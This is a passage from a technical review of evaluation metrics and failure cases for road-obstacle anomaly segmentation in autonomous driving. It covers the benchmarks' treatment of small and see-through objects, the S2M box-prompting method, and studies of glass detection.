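An average of 0.10 percent would be 2,000 pixels in an image of 2 million pixels, or a square about 45 pixels across. Obstacle sizes vary so much that a few large ones pull this average up.

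On LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21, only road and obstacle pixels count, so false alarms elsewhere in the image do not affect the results. Shoeb and colleagues point out that a real car would have to find the road first, often with a separate network. They add that some methods build knowledge of the road into the detector, while others do not use it.

### What pixel-level scores leave out

Two pixel-level metrics dominate the literature. Both start from precision, the share of marked pixels that really belong to an anomalous object, and recall, the share of anomalous pixels that the detector marks. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds:

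$$\text{AuPRC} = \int \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

The area under the precision-recall curve is 100 percent for a perfect ranking of the pixels and, for a random ranking, roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 0.3 percent of the evaluated area on RoadObstacle21. Many papers report a nearly identical quantity called average precision.

The other metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate at 95 percent recall. This is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector marks as anomalous when its threshold is set so that it also marks 95 percent of the anomalous pixels. A lower FPR95 is better.

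Suppose the test images contain one object of 20,000 pixels and ten of 50 pixels each. A detector that marks the large object perfectly and nothing else finds 20,000 of the 20,500 object pixels, a recall of 97.6 percent, but only 1 of the 11 objects. Its AuPRC is at least 97.6 percent, wherever the small objects rank. Its FPR95 is zero despite the ten missed objects, because the large object alone takes recall past 95 percent.

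The same imbalance affects false alarms. If a detector wrongly marks 0.1 percent of a 2-megapixel image, it marks 2,000 wrong pixels, while a 5-by-5-pixel object has 25. Even if the detector also marks all 25, only 1.2 percent of the marked pixels are on the object. On RoadObstacle21, ordinary road pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by about 326 to 1, so an FPR95 of 0.8 percent means about 2.6 wrongly marked pixels for every obstacle pixel.

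A pixel count also doesn't show how the false pixels are arranged. The 2,000 could form one patch beside the kerb or forty patches of 50 pixels scattered across the lane, and a car would have to respond very differently to each.

### Counting objects instead

Component-level metrics count connected regions, so a box of 50 pixels weighs as much as a cow of 20,000. They need a rule for when a region counts as found. The usual basis is intersection over union (IoU), where $G$ is the true region and $P$ the predicted one:

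$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Plain IoU is harsh when one predicted region covers two neighbouring boxes, since each box then seems badly outlined. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* uses an adjusted version, sIoU. Here $P$ stands for all the predicted regions that touch the true region $G$, taken together, and $T$ for the pixels of all the other true regions. The adjusted version leaves out of the denominator any predicted pixels that lie on those other regions:

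$$\text{sIoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G| - |P \cap T|}$$

Chan and colleagues give an example in which an object that shares its predicted region with a larger neighbour has an IoU of 22 percent and an sIoU of 68 percent. They reason that a car needs to locate the anomalous areas, not count the objects in them.

A true region counts as found (a true positive, TP) if its sIoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise as missed (a false negative, FN). A predicted region is a false alarm (FP) if the share of its pixels that lie on true objects, called its positive predictive value, is $\tau$ or less. The three counts combine into

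$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

The benchmark's mean F1 averages the F1 score over eleven values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. The detector that found only the 20,000-pixel object scores 2/(2 + 10 + 0), or 17 percent.

OoDIS measures average precision (AP) over objects rather than pixels. Each predicted object has a confidence and counts as correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold. Varying the minimum confidence gives a precision-recall curve. AP50 is the area under this curve at an IoU threshold of 50 percent, and AP is the average area over ten thresholds from 50 to 95 percent.

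None of these metrics is completely fair to small objects, because an outline that is off by one pixel hurts them more. Suppose a detector finds a square object but marks a border one pixel wide all around it:

| Object | IoU | Thresholds passed for mean F1, of 11 | Thresholds passed for AP, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.51 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 0.69 | 9 | 4 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 0.89 | 11 | 8 |
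| 100 × 100 pixels | 0.96 | 11 | 10 |

A diffuse map can therefore look like a miss in these scores even though the detector did notice something.

Pixels and objects can rank the same detectors quite differently. These are results from Chan and colleagues for the 388 obstacles of RoadObstacle21, in percent except for the counts:

| Method | AuPRC | FPR95 | Obstacles missed (sIoU of 0.25 or less) | False regions at the same threshold | Mean F1 |
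|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 255 | 1,494 | 6.9 |
| Embedding density | 0.8 | 46.4 | 145 | 10,972 | 2.4 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 47.1 | 79 | 580 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 3.1 | 133 | 352 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.1 | 0.8 | 136 | 151 | 54.2 |

Maximized entropy, the retraining on foreign photographs by Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, has by far the best AuPRC, but it misses more than a third of the obstacles. Road inpainting, which repaints patches of road and compares them with the photograph, misses only a fifth of the obstacles, although its two pixel-level scores are much worse. Embedding density, which estimates how common the network's internal features are, finds almost as many obstacles as maximized entropy but produces 34 false regions per image.

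### The 50-pixel rule

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* sets a minimum region size of 50 pixels on the Obstacle track and 500 pixels on the Anomaly track. Shoeb and colleagues object that deleting smaller regions undermines a main advantage of segmentation, the ability to pick out small objects, and that the benchmark may underrate methods that do this well. They also think the rule unduly favors detectors that scatter small false marks over the road, because it removes those marks before they are counted.

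The organisers' case for the rule is that it removes a great many false alarms. It is also optional, and competitors may submit regions that they have cleaned up in their own way. An appendix to the benchmark paper gives results with and without the rule, here for RoadObstacle21 with $\tau$ at 0.5:

| Method | Missed, with rule | Missed, without | False regions, with rule | False regions, without | Mean F1, with rule | Mean F1, without |
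|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 326 | 325 | 1,503 | 9,624 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Road inpainting | 131 | 127 | 586 | 4,789 | 40.2 | 9.3 |
| SynBoost | 185 | 185 | 363 | 1,432 | 40.4 | 19.2 |
| Maximized entropy | 177 | 177 | 158 | 758 | 54.2 | 30.3 |

Without the rule, these four detectors produce about four to eight times as many false regions and find at most four more obstacles. The other seven methods in the appendix also find at most four more. The rule therefore made the detectors of 2021 miss very few additional obstacles.

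However, this may only mean that those detectors rarely outlined a tiny obstacle well enough to count even without the rule. A better detector could lose more correct outlines to it. Chan and colleagues say they based the limits on the smallest labelled objects, yet the smallest obstacle has 18 pixels, and the rule would delete even a perfect outline of it. The rule would also delete a 45-pixel patch lying entirely on a 60-pixel obstacle, although that patch has an sIoU of 0.75.

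The loss from the minimum-size rule was greater on the validation part of Fishyscapes, where the minimum was probably 500 pixels because the paper evaluates this dataset as part of the Anomaly track. Without the rule, SynBoost found 10 more of the 165 objects, but its false regions rose from 62 to 723. Whether dropping the rule is worthwhile depends on how well later processing can filter out 723 false regions in 100 images. A tracker might discard most of them, but it cannot recover the 10 objects once the rule has deleted them.

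### How often detectors find small objects

Chan and colleagues sorted the RoadObstacle21 obstacles by size into eight groups, with 66 in the group with the smallest obstacles and 46 in each of the others. The average sIoU rose with obstacle size. The share of obstacles on which a detector marked no pixels rose as the obstacles got smaller.

The single-pixel count is the published measure that comes closest to separating a weak map from a diffuse one, because an imprecise outline can't turn a detection into a miss. The separation is still incomplete, since an obstacle without a marked pixel may have scores no different from the road's or a faint response just under the threshold. The benchmark uses one threshold for all sizes, set at the best balance of pixel-level precision and recall, and large obstacles dominate that balance. A check in the appendix suggests that the choice of threshold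 matters little overall, since no other threshold would have raised the mean F1 of the six methods tested by more than 4.1 points. But mean F1 covers all sizes, so the smallest group could still have gained more.

The same paper also tested its methods on the LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation dataset, where the average obstacle covers only 0.03 percent of the image. SynBoost, the best method, missed 1,009 of 1,203 obstacles with $\tau$ at 0.25. (The paper's text gives 1,100, but only the 1,009 in its table fits the F1 score printed beside it.) The dataset's makers wanted to test cameras together with laser scanners, so they chose dark and blurred scenes in which some obstacles are barely visible. The result therefore shows how badly camera-only methods can do, but not how much of the failure comes from the obstacles' size.

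OoDIS gives the clearest figures by size. Its makers tested three methods that mark individual unknown objects:

- UGainS computes an anomaly map with RbA, picks widely spaced points in the suspicious areas, and uses them as prompts for the Segment Anything Model.
- Mask2Anomaly joins neighbouring high-scoring pixels into objects and discards those that overlap too much with familiar regions.
- U3HS comes from *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022). It looks for regions where the network is uncertain and groups their pixels by learned features. Unlike the others, it uses neither foreign training objects nor an outside model.

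Earlier papers on these methods had each used a different evaluation procedure. Nekrasov and colleagues changed the standard AP software slightly so that it would include objects as small as 10 pixels. Even so, the 3 by 3 object of the earlier calculations would be too small for the benchmark. The results are in percent:

| Object size | UGainS, AP | UGainS, AP50 | Mask2Anomaly, AP | Mask2Anomaly, AP50 | U3HS, AP | U3HS, AP50 |
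|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.50 | 19.94 | 1.32 | 2.68 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.43 | 55.32 | 30.29 | 53.24 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.41 | 31.69 | 32.19 | 48.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All sizes | 25.19 | 42.81 | 13.73 | 24.30 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Objects under 1,000 pixels are by far the hardest for UGainS and Mask2Anomaly. U3HS gets its highest score on them, although Nekrasov and colleagues write that they are hardest for all three methods. The U3HS scores are so close to zero, however, that their order probably means nothing. No code was available for U3HS, so Nekrasov and colleagues reimplemented it with its authors' help. Judging from sample images, they add that U3HS does spot the anomalous objects but can't outline them accurately. If so, an AP near zero doesn't reflect a good deal of evidence that later processing might use.

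The two methods that work on medium-sized objects, UGainS and Mask2Anomaly, both have an AP50 of about 54 on them, but on objects below 1,000 pixels UGainS scores 20 and Mask2Anomaly less than 3. Loose outlines can't easily explain Mask2Anomaly's fall from 53 to less than 3. At an IoU threshold of 50 percent, an outline two pixels too wide on every side disqualifies only objects less than 10 pixels across, and the size class extends to about 32 pixels across. So unless nearly all the small objects are under 10 pixels across, Mask2Anomaly must be missing most of them, merging them with something else, or ranking them below its false alarms.

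This fits the calculation that a mask-based model may lose a small object abruptly, but doesn't confirm it. UGainS also starts from a mask-based model but does much better. The difference may come from the outside model that draws UGainS's outlines or from RbA's anomaly map, and the table can't show which.

The "under 1,000 pixels" class also covers a wide range of distances. With the LostAndFound camera, a box 30 cm wide and high would drop below 1,000 pixels at about 22 metres and reach the 10-pixel minimum at about 218 metres. An AP of 8.5 for the whole class could therefore include fair detection at 25 metres and none at 100 metres.

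OoDIS also evaluates bounding boxes, the rectangles around objects, and even UGainS has a box AP of only 11.14. Its average recall is 41 percent with up to 100 boxes per image. Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that most objects go undetected, but this recall is an average over the ten strict IoU thresholds, so some of those objects may have a box that fits too loosely.

### Small objects on Indian roads

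*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř et al., 2025) introduces ISSU, a dataset of unstaged anomalies taken from existing recordings of Indian traffic. Annotators looked for unusual objects on the road or within 2 metres of it that could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. The test data consists of 980 single images and another 1,138 from 103 videos, including pictures taken in rain and poor light. Because the training images come from the same kind of streets, researchers can test a detector with or without a change of country between training and testing.

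The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* gives F1 scores for four size classes. It highlights the contrast between RbA and PixOOD, a pixel-level method that compares image features with those of familiar classes and needs no foreign objects for training. The table also includes UNO, which is mask-based like RbA and has an extra learned slot for foreign objects. The RbA and UNO versions shown were trained with outlier exposure. Each cell gives the score for single images first, then the score for video images.

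| Method | Smallest | Small | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 22.4 / 14.6 | 43.6 / 44.3 | 51.2 / 63.1 | 20.3 / 9.1 |
| RbA | 11.9 / 6.5 | 32.7 / 20.5 | 71.4 / 49.3 | 69.9 / 39.8 |
| UNO | 28.5 / 35.2 | 51.1 / 49.3 | 77.8 / 73.2 | 68.3 / 41.9 |

PixOOD, which decides pixel by pixel, finds small anomalies better than RbA, which decides by region, but finds very large ones much worse. The other methods don't support a general rule that pixel-level methods suit small objects and region-level methods suit large ones. UNO, a region-level method, beats PixOOD in both of the smaller classes, and the pixel-level method DaCUP has the lowest score of all nine methods in the smallest class of single images, 0.2. Outlier exposure doesn't clearly help with the smallest anomalies. RbA scores higher on them without it (16.7 and 14.7) than with it.

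The supplement lists the size classes without giving their limits in pixels, so its numbers can't be compared directly with those of OoDIS. But in both, small objects are hard for most methods, and very large ones can be hard as well. In their abstract, Laskar and colleagues also call for improvement on small and large objects.

In their supplement, Laskar and colleagues also defend pixel-level scores. Across the tested methods, pixel-level average precision and F1 for objects are closely correlated, with $R^2$ values of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. They suggest that the wide range of anomaly sizes explains this. So on a varied set, a method that ranks well by pixels tends to rank well by objects too. It may still miss the smallest objects, since F1 over all sizes can be good without them.

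One result in the supplement comes close to showing a map with no usable signal. The team trained RbA on Cityscapes, with and without outlier exposure, and ran it on the Indian images. The version with outlier exposure marked about 80 percent of the anomalous pixels while wrongly marking at most 15 percent of the ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold further brought almost no gain until it reached a critical point. For the version without outlier exposure, FPR95 on the single images was 97.3 percent, so marking 95 percent of the anomalous pixels meant marking nearly the whole image. Some anomalies evidently scored lower than almost all the ordinary pixels around them, so no threshold could have separated them. The supplement's examples include whole objects, not all of them small.

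### Leading scores

The 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists these six methods at the top of the Obstacle track by AuPRC. All of them used outlier exposure, and UNO extends EAM.

| Method | AuPRC | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12 | 0.08 | 57.44 |
| UEM | 94.38 | 0.10 | 43.30 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.22 | 0.20 | 68.15 |
| UNO | 93.19 | 0.16 | 77.65 |
| EAM | 92.87 | 0.52 | 75.58 |
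| LR | 92.00 | 0.20 | 78.40 |

The six methods have almost the same pixel-level scores, and Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing benchmarks saturated. The methods' object-level scores differ widely, and the pixel-level leader comes fifth. Mask2Anomaly's 93.22 also looks less impressive next to its AP of 17.23 on the OoDIS version of the same set, although OoDIS includes the 85 hard images and requires more precise outlines.

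LR, which builds on features of the Segment Anything Model, shows another way a good average can hide complete misses. On LostAndFound-NoKnown it has the best mean F1 in the survey, 72.6, and an AuPRC of 83.7, but its FPR95 is 100 percent. Catching 95 percent of the obstacle pixels would require marking the entire road as an obstacle. The Segment Anything Model outlines only what it is prompted for, so some obstacles may get no mask. If those obstacles all got the lowest possible score, that would explain the result.

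These rankings may change, since the public leaderboard of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* accepts new entries. Mean F1 is also hard to compare between publications. For maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21, the survey reports 48.5 and the original benchmark paper 54.2, although the average sIoU is the same in both. The two publications probably average F1 differently.

High scores on one dataset don't carry over to another. Laskar and colleagues report in their supplement that the best pixel-level average precision is 95.1 on RoadObstacle21 and 95.8 for obstacles in their own single images, but the best F1 falls from 75.0 to 41.5. They also report a best average precision of 96.8 on Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted in, and 74.8 on the real images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Pasting may make objects easier to detect, though the objects also differ between the two sets.

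### What the test images cannot separate

None of these results isolates the effect of size, because an obstacle that covers few pixels is usually far away, and distance also brings blur and lower contrast. Scores also vary with the road surface. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues measured an AuPRC of 98.6 for maximized entropy on gravel and 43.2 where the sun reflects off a wet road. On the additional images, the same method scored 41.0 at night and 30.5 in snowstorms. If the small obstacles in a set are more often on wet roads, a chart of results by size will partly show the effect of glare.

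The benchmarks provide even less information on transparency. Their papers describe labels for class, region and individual object, but none for how much of the background shows through. A detector could miss every glass pane and sheet of plastic film in the test images, and no separate score would show it. In OoDIS, Nekrasov and colleagues also exclude the gaps within complex objects from the evaluation, so where the road shows through a gap in a net or wire object, the anomaly score doesn't affect the result.

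## What authors report about the images their detectors missed

Benchmark scores pool many images, so they don't show what the anomaly map looks like when a detector misses an object. Some authors print images of these misses, usually at the end of a paper or in an appendix. *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (2024), by Zhao, Li and colleagues, presents a method called S2M ("score to mask") and shows two images in which it found nothing. They describe the objects in both as extremely small and translucent. These failures are informative because S2M is designed to get good outlines from poor anomaly maps.

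### From scores to boxes to outlines

S2M runs three networks in sequence. The first produces an ordinary anomaly map. In the main experiments, this first network is RPL (residual pattern learning), which attaches an extra module to a finished segmentation network and leaves that network unchanged. The module trains on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. It learns to alter the network's features so that the classifier's predictions become uncertain wherever such an object appears. The anomaly score is the energy of the altered logits.

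Residual pattern learning (RPL) uses a module that learns to recognise foreign objects on a coarse grid. According to the supplement to *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), a training image of 700 by 700 pixels reaches this module as a grid of 88 by 88 cells, a stride of 8. Although the classifier also receives finer features from an early layer, at half the image's resolution, an object of 3 by 3 pixels fills at most 14 percent of a cell in the module's grid.

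The second network is a Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector that draws rectangles and gives each one a confidence. It receives only the anomaly map, not the photograph. Zhao and colleagues pasted objects from COCO into Cityscapes scenes, ran RPL on the results, and trained the detector to draw the smallest rectangle around each pasted object. They also randomly varied the map's scores by 1 percent to make the detector less sensitive to irregularities in the map.

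The third network, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), receives the photograph and the boxes and outlines the object in each box. S2M combines all the outlines into its result. The whole process took 0.276 seconds per image, compared with 0.217 seconds for RPL alone.

SAM also accepts points, and *UGainS* (2023) uses them. A point marks a location but doesn't show how far the object extends. A point on the wheel of a handcart could mean the wheel, the cart, or the cart and its load, and SAM returns three nested masks for each point. A single false high score can also put a point where there is no object. The detector bases a box on a whole patch of the map, and in training it can learn that a compact blob is usually an object and that a thin line of high scores along a kerb usually isn't. If the box is a few pixels off, SAM can still find the object's edge in the photograph.

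Zhao and colleagues support this argument with example images, not a measured comparison. They add one numerical hint in their 2025 survey. When the training includes foreign objects, UGainS has a worse FPR95 on RoadAnomaly than RbA, the method that supplies its anomaly map.

The effect of an inaccurate box depends on the model that receives it. The supplement to *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (2024) tests FastSAM, a faster substitute for SAM. On the validation images of RoadObstacle21, the two sizes of FastSAM reached an IoU of 27.5 and 24.1 percent, while S2M with SAM and the same amount of training noise reached about 61 percent. Zhao and colleagues concluded from the outlines that SAM handles inaccurate boxes better.

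### How large the improvement is

On those validation images, RPL with its best threshold has an IoU of 28.66 percent, and S2M has 67.64 percent. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, IoU rises from 15.75 to only 30.46 percent. The gain in mean F1 on RoadObstacle21 looks much larger, from 5.72 to 64.96.

This mean F1 is calculated differently from the benchmark's. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* counts objects and averages over stricter and looser definitions of a match. Zhao and colleagues count pixels and average over 100 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest anomaly scores in the dataset. Most of those thresholds are useless for an ordinary anomaly map, because the low ones mark half the street and the high ones mark nothing. S2M gives each pixel inside an outline the confidence of its box, and all other pixels a score of 0. An object whose box has a confidence of 0.9 therefore keeps the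 same outline at about 90 of the 100 thresholds.

The effect of the averaging can be estimated, because IoU and pixel-level F1 at a single threshold are tied together:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

The formula is exact if the IoU comes from one count over all pixels of the dataset, and approximate if it is an average over images. Applied to the published IoU values, it gives the F1 score that RPL would have at its best threshold and S2M with all its boxes:

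| Validation set | RPL, averaged over thresholds | S2M, averaged over thresholds | RPL, best threshold | S2M, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 5.7 | 65.0 | 44.6 | 80.7 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 3.9 | 35.3 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 13.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 82.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 31.6 | 60.4 | 81.5 | 87.3 |
| RoadAnomaly | 24.6 | 61.7 | 67.5 | 73.8 |

Without the averaging, S2M's lead shrinks from 59 points to 36 on RoadObstacle21 and from 37 to 6 on RoadAnomaly, so averaging accounts for most of the reported gain on RoadAnomaly. The averaged figure has some value, since a developer without labelled anomalies may well pick a bad threshold. But it mainly measures how well a method tolerates a poor threshold, and much less how well it outlines objects.

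The 2025 survey nevertheless lists S2M's 64.96 in the same column as the other methods' mean F1. RPL scores 56.69 in that column, about ten times its 5.72 in the S2M paper. RPL's two scores clearly measure different things, so S2M's rank in the survey's column is meaningless.

RPL's AuPRC and IoU on RoadObstacle21 are also hard to reconcile. Its best IoU across the 100 thresholds tested is 28.66 percent. If no threshold gave a higher IoU, its AuPRC could not exceed about 57, but it is 96.91. An AuPRC that high requires an IoU of at least 77 percent at some threshold, which would beat S2M's 67.64. The two scores therefore can't have been computed over the same pixels and thresholds. One possible reason is that the AuPRC covers only the road, as the benchmark prescribes, while the IoU covers the whole image, where RPL's false alarms on houses and trees would lower it. Another is that the best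 threshold fell between two of those tested. Until someone settles this, S2M's 39-point gain in IoU is an uncertain measure of what the boxes add.

S2M's AuPRC, 91.73, is lower than RPL's, but its FPR95 improves from 0.09 to 0.02 percent. Both changes make sense for a method that works with whole outlines. Clean outlines remove false pixels, but an obstacle without a box gets a score of 0, the same as bare road. The low FPR95 shows that at least 95 percent of the obstacle pixels in the 30 validation images lay inside some outline, since otherwise reaching 95 percent would have required marking every pixel. Small obstacles cover few pixels, so the remaining 5 percent could include many of them.

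### Poor maps that the boxes repaired

The best evidence that S2M repairs diffuse maps comes from experiments with weaker score sources. When Zhao and colleagues computed entropy instead of energy from RPL's outputs, the best IoU on RoadObstacle21 was only 1.45 percent. S2M raised it to 42.17 percent. With PEBAL, an older detector trained on foreign objects, S2M raised IoU from 6.74 to 40.77 percent. The maps must have contained recognisable traces of the obstacles, even though no single threshold could separate them from their surroundings.

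The repair still depends partly on the choice of threshold. The entropy version reached its 42 percent IoU with all its boxes included, but its IoU averaged 6.08 percent across confidence thresholds. Most of the useful boxes probably had low confidence, so a developer who kept only confident boxes would have lost them. Boxes also don't always help. With Mask2Anomaly as the source, S2M lowered the IoU on RoadAnomaly from 56.74 to 53.39 percent.

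The results on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, where most objects are small, follow an odd pattern:

| Source of the anomaly map | IoU before S2M | IoU after S2M |
|---|---|---|
| RPL, energy | 15.75 | 30.46 |
| RPL, entropy | 3.63 | 33.17 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 1.57 | 27.94 |
| RbA | 1.52 | 27.27 |

The starting values differ by a factor of ten, but the final ones are all close to 30 percent, so something other than noise in the map seems to set the limit. SAM's size isn't the reason, because the largest version changed the result by only 0.03 points. The averages fit two possible explanations. The same objects may leave too little trace in all four maps, or the box detector may handle small blobs badly whatever their source.

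### Two images without a box

S2M fails when the detector produces no box, because SAM then has no prompt. Zhao and colleagues show two images and report that the best IoU from RPL's scores was 0.03 percent on one and 0.01 percent on the other. They attribute this to the objects' small size and translucence, and say the score maps contained no meaningful information about where the objects were.

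Those two percentages also limit how large the objects can have been. A threshold below every score marks the whole image. If the object has $n$ pixels and the image has $N$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{everything marked}} = \frac{n}{N}$$

Marking every pixel as an anomaly gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, so that share can't be larger than the IoU at the best threshold. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the first object therefore covers at most about 620 pixels and the second about 210, the areas of squares 25 and 14 pixels wide. A 30 cm box would look that large at 28 and 48 metres through the LostAndFound camera.

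The bound rests on several conditions:

- Rounding matters with such small numbers. An IoU printed as 0.03 percent could be almost 0.035, which raises the first limit to about 730 pixels. The second rises to about 310.
- The paper doesn't give the size of the two images. At 2048 by 1024 pixels the limits hardly change, and at 1280 by 720 they fall to about 280 and 90.
- Excluded pixels lower the limits. If only 39 percent of the frame counts, the average for RoadObstacle21, the objects cover at most about 240 and 80 pixels.
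- The threshold must be the best one for each image. Zhao and colleagues speak of the best IoU on these two images, which suggests this, but in their main results they use one threshold per dataset. With a shared threshold the bound fails. An object of 10,000 pixels with only 3 of them marked would also have an IoU of 0.03 percent.

If the thresholds were chosen per image, the IoU also shows how bad the best available map was. For every object pixel marked correctly, about 3,300 pixels in the first image and 10,000 in the second were wrongly marked or missed. That alone doesn't prove that the maps were weak, because a diffuse map could have an equally low IoU. For example, a 20-pixel object in the middle of a high-scoring patch 258 pixels wide would also have an IoU of 0.03 percent. But a patch of that size would be easy to see, and Zhao and colleagues describe maps without distinctive features.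 Their description and the missing boxes suggest that both maps were weak.

So S2M can improve a diffuse anomaly map but not a weak one. A different box detector might have picked up a faint trace in these two maps, but no detector that uses only the anomaly map can find an object that left no trace in it.

The missing box is also hard to notice. Zhao and colleagues ran S2M on 600 Cityscapes images without foreign objects, and it drew no boxes. That is an excellent result for false alarms, although the images closely resemble the training scenes. It also means that S2M outputs the same empty list for a clear road and for a road with an obstacle that RPL didn't register.

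How often this happens is unknown. Zhao and colleagues mention a few instances and show some of them. They used five validation sets containing 230 images in total, but don't say which set the two images came from or how many other failures there were. Authors also choose such images to illustrate a point clearly, so the images aren't a random sample of a method's mistakes.

The two images also don't show whether size or transparency caused the misses, because both objects were small and see-through. Other examples, which were also selected, suggest that neither property always causes a miss. The supplement to *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* describes semi-transparent objects in Fishyscapes that S2M outlined successfully, though they had been artificially pasted into street scenes. The supplement to *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic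 Segmentation* presents five city scenes as evidence that RPL detects small and distant anomalies well.

S2M's training images give one reason to suspect that transparency contributed to the misses. The formula for pasting an object into a street scene has the form of the opacity equation, but its mask contains only zeros and ones, so each pixel comes entirely from either the street or the pasted photograph. A glass cut out of a COCO photograph would still show the tablecloth behind it instead of the road. The box detector therefore isn't trained on the faint scores that a see-through object on asphalt might produce. Such training might not have helped with these two images, since it can't add information to an empty score map.

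### Camouflage, distance and familiar shapes

Di Biase and colleagues sort the failures of SynBoost, their reconstruction method, into three groups: scenes that don't look like a city, objects that blend into the background, and small objects that cover only a few pixels. Unlike the S2M examples, this list separates small size from low contrast, so in their judgement either can cause a failure by itself. They don't give pixel counts or contrast values for the images.

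A solid object that blends with the background can produce the same camera signal as a transparent one. A solid grey object with a brightness of 124 would stand out from the asphalt exactly as little as the see-through object in the earlier brightness example. Its texture or shadow may still make it detectable, whereas the road's texture shows through the see-through object.

SynBoost seems to fail on more than a handful of images. When set to catch 95 percent of the anomalous pixels in the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images, it also wrongly marked about 40 percent of the ordinary pixels, averaged over five training runs. Some anomalous pixels therefore scored lower than a large share of the ordinary ones. The figure doesn't show whether those anomalous pixels belonged to small objects, camouflaged objects or large objects that were badly outlined.

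Mask-based models also miss objects by classifying them as something familiar. In the supplement to *RbA*, Nayal and colleagues name high similarity to known classes as a common reason for failure. Their examples are tractors and boats that resemble cars and trucks, distant animals that the model classifies as pedestrians, and a toy car on the road that it labels as a car with high confidence. The RbA score is low in these cases because the object scores highly for one known class.

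Nayal and colleagues attribute the mislabelling of distant animals as pedestrians to the large number of pedestrians in the training data and the likeness between legged animals and people. Less detail is visible at a distance to tell them apart, so a small object can get a confident wrong label instead of a faint anomaly score. This mistake is much less dangerous for a vehicle than a label of "road", because the ordinary segmentation still shows a pedestrian and gives the car a reason to slow down, even though the anomaly map is weak there. The toy car is a similar case, except that the vehicle may misjudge its distance. Nayal and colleagues point out that a small car in an image may be a toy nearby or a real car far away, and telling them apart may take information about depth or scale.

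### Reports from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues repeat the warning that S2M's box detector may overlook extremely small road obstacles that the anomaly detector didn't notice. They no longer mention translucence, and they add no new images or counts. This confirms that they still regarded the problem as open a year later, but it isn't independent evidence, because all three of them worked on S2M.

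Newer methods still find regions first. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, also generate boxes for unknown objects. They use the boxes either to remove false alarms from an existing anomaly map or to prompt a segmentation model. If an object had no box, the first version could discard its scores as a false alarm, and the second would not outline it.

*SAFe* (2026) outlines segments independently of the anomaly map, by prompting SAM3, a later version of SAM, with a regular grid of points across the photograph. It then gives each segment the average anomaly score of its pixels. This can produce a segment where the anomaly map has no peak, but if the pixels in it score as low as road, so does the segment. The paper describes the opposite error, in which a few false high scores spread over a whole harmless segment. To counter this, the method has SAM3 outline the road,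 sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and sets those areas to the lowest score in the image. If SAM3 included a small or see-through object in its outline of the road, this step would erase even a strong anomaly score.

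## Tests on glass and other see-through objects

The two S2M failures do not show whether transparency alone can hide an object. Research on glass helps answer this question because most of its test objects are large and many are almost perfectly clear.

### What a see-through object shows the camera

A clear pane has almost no colour or texture of its own. Inside its outline, the camera records the scene behind it, so the background term dominates the opacity equation. *Large-Field Contextual Feature Learning for Glass Detection* (Mei, Yang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the key challenge. Anything can appear behind glass, so a network has no fixed pattern to learn.

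Glass still leaves some evidence that it is there. The edge of a pane bends light and often shows up as a thin bright or dark line. The surface reflects lamps and sky as bright spots, sometimes doubled because the front and back faces each reflect. The glass may tint or blur the background slightly, and thick or curved pieces shift it sideways. Frames and dirt are opaque and easier to detect. The drone in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out a pane's position from the depth of its visible frame and edges. In one scene in *TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024), dust on a pane reflected enough laser light for the robot to register an ordinary obstacle.

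Three kinds of road object can look equally faint on average but differ in what they do to the asphalt behind them:

- A transparent object, such as a clear acrylic panel fallen from a lorry, gives a sharp view of the road. Cracks and grain remain visible through it.
- A translucent object, such as a white polythene sheet from a building site, scatters light. If the sheet billows well above the road, it blurs the asphalt into a smooth patch. If it lies flat, the grain shows through, as print does through tracing paper.
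- A merely low-contrast object, such as a grey concrete block, is opaque but about as bright as the road. It hides the asphalt completely and has a texture and usually a shadow of its own.

### Finding glass by its edges and surroundings

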